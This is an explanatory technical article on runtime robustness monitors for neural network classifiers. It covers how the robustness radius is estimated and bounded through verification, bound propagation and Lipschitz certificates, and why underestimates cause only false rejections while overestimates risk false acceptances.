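# Runtime robustness monitors for neural networks: estimating the robustness radius, and what errors in the estimate cost

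## What does a runtime robustness monitor check?

A runtime robustness monitor is a program that runs alongside a neural network and checks each input as it arrives. It lets the network's answer through only if it can show that every slightly different input would have produced the same answer. Otherwise it raises an alarm, and the rest of the system has to work without the network's answer. This check is needed because networks that classify images with high accuracy can switch to a different answer when an image changes by an amount that no person would notice.

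A runtime robustness monitor checks whether a disturbance up to a fixed size could have changed a network's output. For example, a network in a car may classify what the forward camera sees as pedestrian, vehicle or empty road, and the emergency brake may stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for another vehicle. The monitor then checks whether a disturbance could have turned "pedestrian" into "vehicle". *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar braking system as an example and lists ways an image can go wrong before the network receives it. A failing sensor can add noise or shift pixels, snow, fog and darkness can change the whole scene, and an attacker can paint black lines on the road that the network takes for a lane. A robustness monitor covers only the disturbances that amount to small changes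 in pixel values.

### Scores, distances and the robustness radius

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, here a list of pixel brightnesses, and returns one label from a fixed set. The network computes a score for each label, and f returns the label with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If the top two scores are 7.1 for "pedestrian" and 6.4 for "vehicle", the margin is 0.7.

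The margin is measured in units of score and the disturbance in units of brightness, so a large margin doesn't guarantee safety. Where the scores change steeply, a disturbance of a few grey levels can wipe out a large margin. An adversarial example is an input that lies close to x but receives a different answer. Despite the name, nothing in the mathematics requires intent, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

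"Close" needs a measure of distance, which mathematicians call a norm. The two common ones are the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change in any single pixel. They can give very different values for the same change, so a robustness figure means little unless the norm is known. For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in L-infinity and 0.28 in L2, while turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in both.

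The robustness radius of an input is the largest distance by which the input can change, in any direction, without changing the network's answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, write it in this form:

r(x) = the largest η such that f(y) = f(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ η

The robustness ball is the set of all inputs within that radius of x. The radius r(x) is also the distance from x to the nearest input with a different answer. Some papers include correctness in the definition. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) sets the radius to zero when the network's answer is wrong, which suits scoring on a labelled test set. A monitor cannot use that definition because the live picture has no label.

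The radius has an exact formula for a linear classifier with two labels, which computes w·x + b and chooses a label by the sign. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives the L2 radius as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Take an image of two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.8), with weights w = (3, 4) and b = −2. The score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 2 = 3, the length of w is 5, and the radius is 3/5 = 0.6. In the L-infinity norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 7, so the radius is only about 0.43. It is smaller because an L-infinity disturbance can change both pixels by the full amount at once. Deep networks have no such formula, which causes most of the difficulty of monitoring them.

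The tolerance, ε, is the size of change that the system must withstand. Engineers set it before deployment, based on the sensor noise they expect or the attacks they want to resist. An exact monitor would accept an input if and only if r(x) ≥ ε.

### Why tests before deployment do not settle the matter

Engineers can verify the network before the car leaves the factory, usually by taking a set of test images, checking a ball of radius ε around each one and reporting the share that pass. A live picture will normally lie outside all of these balls, and the results then guarantee nothing about it, as Liu and colleagues point out.

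The share can still serve as a forecast if the test images follow the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system receives in use. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) show that an attacker who has planted a hidden trigger in the network during training can violate this condition just by adding the trigger to live inputs.

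Tests with random noise are even weaker. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that a classifier can withstand randomly sampled disturbances yet fail under small worst-case ones that are easy to construct. A monitor that only added random noise to the live image and checked whether the classifier's answer changed could miss this weakness.

The more ambitious plan is to verify the whole input space once and for all. This cannot succeed for any network that gives more than one answer, because, as Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) observe in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, such a network has boundaries between its answers, and some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary. The property therefore has to be narrower. Liu and colleagues state it for every input that people can recognise and that the network classifies correctly, but they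 concede that nobody can check it, because the input space is huge and no complete record of the right answers exists.

Even weaker versions of the property are hard to certify for large networks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* that the best existing whole-domain method can handle at most several thousand neurons. Modern networks typically have millions or billions, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* describes a sampling method that works on large networks because its sample size does not grow with the input dimension, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

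Even a perfect robustness result for the whole input space would still leave some inputs near the decision boundaries. Some images the system receives during operation will be among them, and the system has to identify these as they arrive.

### Two forms of the check

In Form A, the monitor checks whether the live input's own radius, r(x), is at least ε. The monitor of Liu and colleagues works this way, as do the networks of Leino and colleagues, which have an extra output meaning "not robust here". The certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) also does this check, testing each answer as the network produces it.

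The ball in form A is correctly centred on the picture that arrived, even though that picture may already contain the disturbance. Suppose noise or an attacker moved the clean picture x by at most ε, and the monitor received x′. If r(x′) ≥ ε, then x lies inside the ball around x′ and has the same answer. Acceptance therefore means that no disturbance up to ε has altered the answer. This argument requires distance to be the same in both directions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives a case from text where it is not. If the attacker inserts words, the check has to cover deletions.

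Leino and colleagues prove that, under Form A, two accepted inputs with different answers lie more than 2ε apart, because their balls cannot overlap. The system therefore gives no answer for a band of inputs between any two classes.

In Form B, engineers do the heavy computation before deployment, when they choose reference points with known labels and verify a ball around each. At runtime the monitor only measures distances, and accepts a live input if it falls inside one of the balls. The balls can be larger than those around single test images. *DeepSafe* (2017) groups training inputs that lie close together and share a label, then verifies a region around each group. According to guidance from the University of York, verifying such a region guarantees that the network gives the same label to every input closer to the group's centre than the verified radius.

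When a form B monitor accepts a live picture, the network gives it the same answer as a reference picture that a person has labelled. This connects the answer to a human judgement, which form A never does. But form B guarantees less about the inputs around the live picture. If a verified ball has radius 0.50 and the picture lies 0.49 from its centre, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same only within 0.01 of the picture.

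Two similar methods are easy to confuse with these checks. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies a rule that answers only when the input lies within a set distance of a labelled training example, measured on the network's internal features, and otherwise returns "don't know". This rule resembles form B but has no verified ball. The monitor in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) stores past inputs and raises an alarm when a new input resembles an old one but has received a dissimilar answer. It detects instability only after it has occurred, so an input close to a boundary passes if no similar input came before.

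### Acceptance, rejection and the two errors

A monitor accepts an input by passing on the network's answer, and rejects it by raising the alarm and withholding the answer, which Lorenz and colleagues call abstaining. After a rejection, the system turns to its fallback: it may read the sensor again, hand over to a simpler controller or a person, or stop. Availability is the share of inputs, or of operating time, for which the system delivers the network's answer. It matters because safety alone is easy to achieve. Leino and colleagues remark that a model trivially satisfies their robustness property if it refuses every input, and a car that braked for every object it sensed would have much the same defect.

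The exact monitor supplies the standard for errors.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| True radius at least ε | correct acceptance | false rejection (false positive) |
| True radius below ε | false acceptance (false negative) | correct rejection |

The table does not use human labels, so a misclassified picture with a large radius counts as a correct acceptance. The network's answer for that picture is stable, even though it is wrong.

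Here "positive" always means that the monitor raised an alarm. Papers differ on this, so a reader comparing their error rates can easily get them backwards. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), the monitor returns "true" when it raises an alarm, so a needless alarm is a false positive, as it is here. Lorenz and colleagues count a successful proof of robustness as the positive result, so a needless alarm is a false negative.

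Other terms differ in substance. Liu and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for the share of correctly classified inputs that their monitor rejects. Some of those inputs may have a true radius below the threshold, and the exact monitor would reject those too. Zargarbashi and colleagues use "false approval" for an accepted input whose answer the disturbance has flipped. This is narrower than a false acceptance, which requires only that some change within ε could flip the answer.

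### Complete and incomplete verification

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a distance ε, and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every input within ε of the original. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion. A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it confirms every robust input. A sound but incomplete verifier may reach no conclusion on a robust input.

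Form A needs one call to the verifier, at distance ε. Finding the radius takes a series of calls. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the standard method, a binary search that tests the distance halfway between a known lower and upper limit, keeps the half that contains the radius, and repeats.

Complete verification is slow because it may have to solve a very large number of linear problems. Most common networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The network is linear and easy to analyse as long as no unit's input changes sign. Inside a ball, many of these inputs may change sign, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, each a separate linear problem. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units, which allow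 about 10⁹⁰ combinations in the worst case. In practice, their algorithm avoids checking most of these combinations separately.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists, since a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once. Proving that a property holds for every input is the complementary problem, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that it is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks only four units wide.

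Liu and colleagues timed verifiers on a network of 100 neurons, tiny even in 2020. One call to a complete verifier took 11 seconds on average, and one call to an incomplete verifier took less than a second. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. Verifiers have improved since, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge, and Brau and colleagues consider complete verification infeasible for real-time use on any network of interesting size.

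Monitors therefore work with estimates. An incomplete verifier checks a larger, simpler set in place of the exact set of outputs that the ball can produce. Such a calculation gives a certified radius, which Zhai and colleagues define as a value between zero and the true radius. A pessimistic monitor compares this value with ε, and so accepts only inputs that the exact monitor would also accept. But it also makes false rejections. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) notes that its own fast bound may be loose, in which case the network rejects more points than necessary.

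## Why does underestimating the radius cause only false rejections?

A pessimistic monitor never overestimates the robustness radius, so if its estimate is at least the tolerance ε, the true radius is too. The monitor can therefore err only by rejecting a stable input because the estimate is below ε.

This is easy to check by hand for a linear classifier with two input values. It computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and answers "pedestrian" if the score is above zero and "vehicle" if it is below. The input (3, 1) has a score of 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the exact L2 radius is 8/5 = 1.6, and the nearest point on the boundary is (2.04, −0.28).

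The 5 is the steepness of the score, the most the score can change when the input moves by one unit. A monitor for a deep network usually doesn't have the exact value. If it uses a safe but loose upper limit of 8, it estimates the radius as 8/8 = 1.0. If it uses the average steepness over all directions, about 3.2, it estimates the radius as 8/3.2 = 2.5.

| Steepness used | Estimated radius | Decision at ε = 1.2 | Decision at ε = 2 |
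|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (too high) | 1.0 | rejects: false rejection | rejects: correct |
| 5 (exact) | 1.6 | accepts: correct | rejects: correct |
| 3.2 (too low) | 2.5 | accepts: correct | accepts: false acceptance |

The overestimate of 2.5 causes no error at ε = 1.2, because the true radius is also above 1.2. A monitor makes an error only when ε lies between the estimate and the true radius.

### The proof

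Write r(x) for the true radius and r̂(x) for the estimate, and assume that r̂(x) ≤ r(x) for every input x. If the pessimistic monitor accepts x, then ε ≤ r̂(x) ≤ r(x), so the exact monitor accepts x too. The inputs that the pessimistic monitor accepts are therefore a subset of those that the exact monitor accepts:

{x : r̂(x) ≥ ε} ⊆ {x : r(x) ≥ ε}

A false acceptance requires r(x) < ε ≤ r̂(x), which is impossible when r̂(x) ≤ r(x). The only possible error is a false rejection, where r̂(x) < ε ≤ r(x).

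The argument holds for each input separately, including one that an attacker has chosen, so it does not depend on the operational profile. The same inequality makes test scores pessimistic. Zhai and colleagues note that the share of test inputs that fail certification is never lower than the share on which the network is truly wrong or unstable.

The proof does not limit the number of false rejections. If the estimate is zero for every input, the assumption holds, but the monitor rejects everything. A limit requires a second assumption, about how far the estimate can fall below the true radius. If r̂(x) is always at least a fraction c of r(x), the monitor can falsely reject only inputs whose true radius is between ε and ε/c. On their network of 100 neurons, Liu and colleagues found that some estimates were zero and the rest were between 44% and 100% of the exact radius. With c = 0.44, the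 monitor can falsely reject an input with a true radius above about 2.3ε only if its estimate is zero.

### What an acceptance guarantees

In form A, acceptance by the exact monitor means that no disturbance up to ε has already altered the answer. The pessimistic monitor gives the same guarantee. If it accepts the live input x′, and the clean input x lies within ε of x′, then

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ≤ r̂(x′) ≤ r(x′)

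and so f(x) = f(x′).

Suppose the live input is (3, 1) and ε is 0.9. The monitor with the estimate of 1.0 accepts. A move of 0.9 changes the score by at most 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so the clean input scored at least 3.5 and was also classified as "pedestrian". Now suppose ε is 2 and the monitor uses the estimate of 2.5. The clean input could have been (1.8, −0.6), which is exactly 2 away and has a score of −2. The disturbance would then have changed the answer from "vehicle" to "pedestrian", and the monitor would still accept it.

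Leino and colleagues proved that accepted inputs with different answers lie more than twice the checked radius apart. So if a monitor checks each input at radius ε/2, any two accepted inputs within ε of each other have the same answer. This result covers a disturbance only if the monitor would also have accepted the clean input, which it never receives, so an engineer can't safely use it to halve the tolerance and reject fewer inputs. In the example with ε = 2, an exact check at radius 1 accepts the disturbed input (3, 1), whose radius is 1.6. The clean input (1.8, −0.6) has a radius of only 0.4 and would have raised the alarm, but after the disturbance the monitor accepts the answer "pedestrian".

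### Estimates that err low

A sound verifier never confirms a distance above the true radius. When Liu and colleagues find a radius by binary search, they use the lower of the two final limits because the verifier has confirmed it. This limit starts at zero, so the result is valid even if the verifier confirms nothing. In their experiment with exact radii, the two limits ended less than 0.001 apart, but the upper one would not have been guaranteed to stay within the true radius.

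A valid Lipschitz bound also errs low. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on steepness that holds in all directions, either everywhere or within a stated region. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove the resulting bound for any number of labels. For each rival label j, let gⱼ(x) be the winning score minus the score of j, and let Lⱼ be a Lipschitz constant for gⱼ. A change of length d lowers gⱼ by at most Lⱼd, so label j cannot overtake the winner while d is less than gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ. The radius is therefore at least the smallest of these quotients:

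r(x) ≥ minⱼ gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ

A constant that is larger than necessary makes the quotient smaller, as the 8 did in the example. Even the best possible constant can give too low an estimate, because the score may be steepest somewhere off the path to the boundary. Brau and colleagues show that, with two labels, the estimate is too low wherever the score grows more slowly than its Lipschitz constant allows. In the linear example, the steepness is the same everywhere, so the best possible constant gives the exact radius.

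### Estimates that err high

If an adversarial example exists at distance d, the true radius is at most d. A monitor that used d as its estimate could therefore overestimate the radius but never underestimate it. In the linear example, a search that changes only one value at a time reaches the boundary after lowering x₂ by 2 or x₁ by about 2.67. The monitor would then estimate the radius as 2, although the true radius is 1.6, and would falsely accept the input at ε = 1.8.

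A better search for adversarial examples brings the estimated radius closer to the true one, but any remaining error is still an overestimate. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tests networks that label every pixel of an image. It runs three attacks on each image and keeps the most damaging result, but still treats that result as possibly too optimistic about the worst case. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that attack algorithms are not optimal, so the distances they find tend to be too large, whereas a security guarantee needs a lower bound.

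### Estimates that can err either way

CLEVER, the method that Goodfellow criticises, comes from Weng and colleagues. It uses their Lipschitz bound but estimates the constant from random samples. In their experiments, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, computed the steepness at each point and kept the highest value in each batch. They then fitted a distribution to those maxima and took its upper end as the Lipschitz constant. If the fitted value is below the true maximum, the estimated radius can be too large. The radius can be too small if the fitted value is above the true maximum, or if the steepest point is far from the path to the boundary.

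Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances that a strong attack needed to reach a chosen wrong label. When the target was the least likely label, the L2 score exceeded the attack distance for 25% of images on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, and for at most 4% on two other large networks. Each of these cases is a proven overestimate, although the reported excess was fairly small. The true share of overestimates may be higher, because the comparison misses any that fall below the attack distance.

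Goodfellow objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gives a counterexample. He takes a fragile network and adds a step that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels before the network processes it. The network behaves almost as before, but its output is now flat at nearly every point and changes only in jumps. The steepness measured at random samples is therefore zero, and the network looks highly robust. CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very narrow ramp. Random samples almost never land on the ramps, so the estimate is wrong in the same way, and the user gets no warning.

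*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing slopes, and that a large number of random points is likely to escape a small flat region. It accepts that a layer that rounds the input needs separate treatment. This is a reasonable defence of using CLEVER to compare networks, but it is not enough for a monitor, because the points could still all land in the flat region and lead to a false acceptance.

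Average sensitivity is a cruder measure. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, attacks a network on many inputs, divides the change in the output by the change in the input each time, and takes the geometric mean. Kent then estimates an input's radius by dividing the distance from its scores to the nearest tie by this mean. In Kent's example, a distance of about 0.47 and a mean of 25 give a radius of about 0.019. Kent warns that the method substantially overestimates the certified radius, because it uses a mean where a guarantee requires a maximum. For an input in an unusually flat region, the same mean can be too high and the estimate too low. Kent defends the larger radius as one within which an attack will very probably fail, but that claim is about typical inputs, and a monitor has to assess each input individually.

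### Why a failed search is not a certificate

A monitor could also run an attack on each live input and accept the input if the attack finds nothing within ε. In the linear example with ε = 1.8, the search that changes one value at a time finds nothing, since it needs a distance of at least 2. It misses (1.92, −0.44), which is exactly 1.8 away and has a score of −1, because reaching that point requires changing both values at once.

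Random changes rarely cross the decision boundary when the input has many values. Suppose the true radius is 80% of ε. With two input values, about one in five random changes of size ε crosses the boundary of a linear classifier. With 784 values, as in an MNIST image, fewer than one in 10¹⁷⁰ does.

Attacks on real networks follow the slope of the scores and are far more efficient, but they can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making those slopes useless to an attacker, an effect that new attacks could get around. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter conclude in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the most one can usually say about such a defence is that a specific attack found no adversarial example.

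A search that finds no adversarial example proves robustness only if an argument covers the points it did not test. For a linear classifier, the score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weight vector w, so one test at distance ε in that direction is enough. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives comparable conditions for attacks that paraphrase a text, such as that the tested paraphrases cover the neighbourhood densely enough. These results rest on a linear approximation of the network. Where no such argument exists, the paper recommends reporting a failed attack together with the search procedure, and not as evidence of robustness.

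Searching for counterexamples is still useful for testing certificates. A single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes the certificate (*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, 2026).

### Conditions of the guarantee

The subset proof needs r̂(x) ≤ r(x) for the network that is running. A bug in the program that computes the bound can violate this condition even if the underlying theorem is correct. Tobler and colleagues showed this with the certifier published by Leino and colleagues. They trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, two changes that cancel out. A bug then made the certifier compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small. It reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples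 within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

Approximation can violate the inequality even when the code has no bugs. Power iteration, a common way to estimate how much a layer can stretch its input, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimated constant is too small and the radius too large, the same mistake as using 3.2 in place of 5.

The radius must also be measured in the same norm as the disturbance. In the example the L2 radius is 1.6, but lowering both values by 1.5, a change of only 1.5 in L-infinity, takes the score from 8 to −2.5. For an input with n values, an L2 certificate of size r covers L-infinity changes only up to r/√n, which is r/28 for an MNIST image. An L-infinity certificate of size r does cover L2 changes up to r, because no change is larger in L-infinity than in L2. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network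 Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares L-infinity attacks with L2 certificates of the same numerical size, so it describes the comparison as a consistency check and not as proof that the certificates cover the attacks.

Finally, ε must be at least as large as the real disturbance. Suppose that ε is 1.2 but the disturbance moved the clean input by 1.7, from (1.98, −0.36) to (3, 1). The clean score was −0.5 and the live score is 8, so the answer has changed. Even the exact monitor accepts the live input, because the input's radius of 1.6 is above 1.2. The monitor has met its specification, so this is not a false acceptance but a result of the engineers setting the tolerance too low. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that rotating or shifting an image is unlikely to fall within the usual norm-based limits.

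### Certain bounds and probable bounds

Some methods guarantee r̂(x) ≤ r(x) only with a stated probability, 1 − α. In randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analyse, a smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label that the network gives most often. A program estimates from a sample of the network's answers how often it gives that label, and computes a radius from the estimate. With probability at least 1 − α, the program either declines to certify or returns a radius that is valid for the smoothed classifier. The guarantee does not cover the original network.

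Cohen and colleagues mostly used α = 0.001, so each call had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that was too large. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so this α would allow up to 108 invalid radii an hour. Fewer inputs would be falsely accepted, because an invalid radius causes a false acceptance only if ε lies between it and the true radius. Even so, the subset relation no longer holds with certainty, and engineers have to choose α with the number of inputs in mind.

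### Stable answers and correct answers

False rejections and false acceptances here are errors about whether an answer is robust, and a robust answer can still be wrong, as Brau and colleagues also stress. A classifier that labelled every picture "vehicle" would have an unlimited radius everywhere. A monitor could accept all its answers without a false acceptance, but a car using this classifier would never recognise a pedestrian.

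If the network classifies the clean input correctly and the disturbance is no larger than ε, an accepted answer is correct, because it is the same answer the network gives for the clean input. This guarantee doesn't apply when the network misclassifies the clean input. On one digit classifier, the monitor of Liu and colleagues rejected 75% of the undisturbed images that the network had misclassified. Cullen and colleagues object that a certified radius is commonly described as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The live input may itself be an adversarial example with a radius large enough to be certified, and the nearest input with a different answer may then be the correctly classified original. They conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information, which goes too far for a system with a known limit on disturbances.

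## How can the radius be bounded while the system runs?

A pessimistic monitor must finish its calculation before the system acts on the network's answer. For a camera, that can leave about 33 milliseconds for the monitor and the network together. The two main deterministic methods, whose bounds hold with certainty, are bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates. Bound propagation computes limits on how far the scores can change when the input moves by at most ε. A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by a limit, computed in advance, on how steeply the scores can change. Both methods can fail to prove that a stable input is stable, so a monitor may also run a slower exact solver on the inputs they leave undecided.

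### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with a simple shape that contains every input in the ball and carries it through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, the program computes a new shape that contains every value the layer could produce. Urban's *Static Analysis for Machine Learning* describes this as a forward analysis, in which the answer is stable if the final shape lies entirely within the region for the expected label. In the simplest version, the monitor accepts if the winning label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score.

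A network with two ReLU units is enough to show where the looseness comes from. It takes two input values and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The score for "pedestrian" is h₁ and the score for "vehicle" is h₂. The live input (2, 1) gets scores of 3 and 1, so the network classifies it as "pedestrian" with a margin of 2. As long as x₁ is positive, the classification changes only when x₂ falls below zero. The true radius is therefore 1 in both the L2 and L-infinity norms.

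The simplest shape is a separate interval for each number. With an L-infinity tolerance of 0.7, x₁ lies between 1.3 and 2.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 1.7. The sum x₁ + x₂ then lies between 1.6 and 4.4, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between −0.4 and 2.4. The "pedestrian" score is therefore at least 1.6 and the "vehicle" score at most 2.4. These ranges overlap, so the check cannot prove that the input is stable, even though it is.

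The lowest "pedestrian" score requires x₁ = 1.3 and the highest "vehicle" score requires x₁ = 2.7. No single input has both values, but separate intervals don't capture the fact that the two units share an input. In this example, the interval check succeeds only if 3 − 2ε is above 1 + 2ε, so it works only for ε below 0.5, half the true radius. This loss of precision usually grows with the number of layers and with ε, as Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) note for incomplete verifiers in general in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. However, computing the intervals takes little computation, about as much as two forward passes (ordinary runs of the network). The program carries the midpoints through the network as usual and the half-widths through the same layers with the absolute values of the weights.

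A zonotope is a shape that preserves how the units' values are linked. The program writes x₁ as 2 + 0.7a and x₂ as 1 + 0.7b, where a and b each range from −1 to 1. The inputs to the two units are then 3 + 0.7a + 0.7b and 1 + 0.7a − 0.7b. Subtracting the second from the first cancels a and leaves 2 + 1.4b, which is at least 0.6. This bound would be exact if both inputs were always positive.

However, the second unit's input can fall to −0.4, so its ReLU bends inside the range, and a zonotope cannot represent the bend exactly. The program therefore encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. The upper line rises from 0 at an input of −0.4 to 2.4 at an input of 2.4. At the worst input, (1.3, 0.3), the unit's true output is 1.0 and the line gives 1.2. This lowers the bound on the margin from 0.6 to 0.4, which is still positive, so the monitor accepts. Repeating the calculation for other tolerances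 shows that the check succeeds up to about 0.83.

Linear bound propagation, used in the CROWN family of verifiers, also encloses each bending ReLU between two lines. The lines need not be parallel, and the program carries the resulting inequalities back from the scores to the input, so it can choose a better lower line. In the example, the method reaches the same 0.83 because only the upper line affects the result. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, describe interval and zonotope methods as cruder but very fast, and note that CROWN applies to any feed-forward network.

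Tighter shapes take longer to compute. A linear program can search for the worst case under all the line constraints at once. Semidefinite programs add quadratic constraints that describe each ReLU more closely. According to Maleki and Adibi, they usually give the strongest certificates of this kind but are hard to run on deep networks.

How a network is trained matters as much as its shape. If a network is trained to do well under interval bounds, a different verifier may certify far fewer inputs. Maleki and Adibi discuss this mismatch at length. Engineers planning to run a robustness monitor would therefore benefit from choosing the verifier it will use before they train the network.

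### From a yes or no to a radius

Each of these checks shows whether one particular distance can be confirmed, and a binary search uses the results to find a radius. Suppose the search in the example starts with limits of 0 and 1 and uses the zonotope check. It tests 0.5 and 0.75, which pass, then 0.875, which fails, then 0.8125, which passes. After these four calls, the certified radius is 0.8125. Every call halves the remaining gap, so ten calls reduce a gap of 1 to about 0.001. More calls bring the result closer to 0.83, the largest distance this check can confirm, but the search would need a complete verifier to approach the true radius of 1.

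A monitor with a fixed tolerance can skip the search and make one call, at that tolerance. Katz and colleagues expect the acceptable distance to differ between inputs, so that engineers would have to set it individually. The monitor would still need only one call per input. Finding the radius itself takes ten calls, which is worthwhile only if the system uses its size, for example to record how close the accepted inputs came to the limit.

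### Lipschitz margins

A Lipschitz certificate produces a radius without any search. Let s(x) be the list of all scores, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for the whole list: if the input moves by a distance d, the list moves by at most L·d, with both distances in the L2 norm. The gap between the winning score and a rival's score is the product of s(x) with a list that has +1 for the winner, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. That list has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a product changes by at most the length of one list times the length of the change in the other, so the gap changes by at most √2·L·d. The rival cannot overtake the winner while this is smaller than the gap, which gives

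r(x) ≥ margin / (√2·L)

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the winner's score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount. Brau and colleagues also give the formula for other norms. In L-infinity, the divisor is 2L because both scores can move by the full L·d at once.

The usual way to find L is to multiply the spectral norms of the layers. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a change in its input. ReLUs don't increase L because they never lengthen a change. In the example, the first layer's weights lengthen every change by a factor of √2, and the scores are the outputs of the two units. So L is √2, and the certified radius is 2 / (√2 × √2) = 1, which equals the true radius.

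Adding a third label can lower the certified radius even when that label is far from winning. Suppose the network also has a score for "empty road" equal to 2 − 2h₁, which is −4 for the live input. The true radius is still 1, because "vehicle" remains the nearest rival. But the new score is steep enough to raise L to √10, or about 3.16, so the certified radius drops to 2 / 4.47, or about 0.45.

The bound of Weng and colleagues avoids this problem, because it uses one constant per pair of labels. To find such a constant, Tobler and colleagues multiply the spectral norms of all layers except the last, then multiply the result by the length of the difference between the two labels' rows in the last weight matrix. The calculation for the example is:

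| Rival of "pedestrian" | Gap in score | Constant for the pair | Gap / constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle | 2 | √2 × √2 = 2 | 1.00 |
| empty road | 7 | √2 × 3 ≈ 4.24 | 1.65 |

The smallest quotient is the certified radius, so the monitor again obtains 1.

These constants depend only on the weights and hold for every input, so engineers compute them once, after training. A network with ten labels needs 45, one for each pair of labels. For each live input, the monitor subtracts each of the other nine scores from the highest and checks that every gap is larger than ε times the constant for that pair. This adds almost no computation to the forward pass. Tobler and colleagues' certifier has the same two stages. Because the first stage runs only once, they could use a slower method that guarantees valid upper bounds. An invalid constant would affect every decision the monitor makes, and any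 change to the weights requires new constants.

A local Lipschitz constant covers only the ball around the current input, so it is never larger than the global constant and can be much smaller. But the program must recompute it for each input, and Leino and colleagues point out that this also takes more memory, since every input in a batch needs its own bound.

For ordinary networks, the global constant is too large to certify a useful radius. Leino and colleagues computed an upper bound on it of more than ten million for a conventionally trained classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. With that bound, even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than one millionth. Computing the constant more accurately would not by itself solve the problem, because such networks really are fragile. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture on which a standard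 network's margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

### Networks trained for the check

Leino and colleagues train what they call globally robust networks, which have the Lipschitz check built in. These networks have an extra output for abstaining. Its score is found by adding to each rival's score the most that the rival could gain on the winner within ε, then taking the highest sum. If this exceeds the winning score, the network gives no answer.

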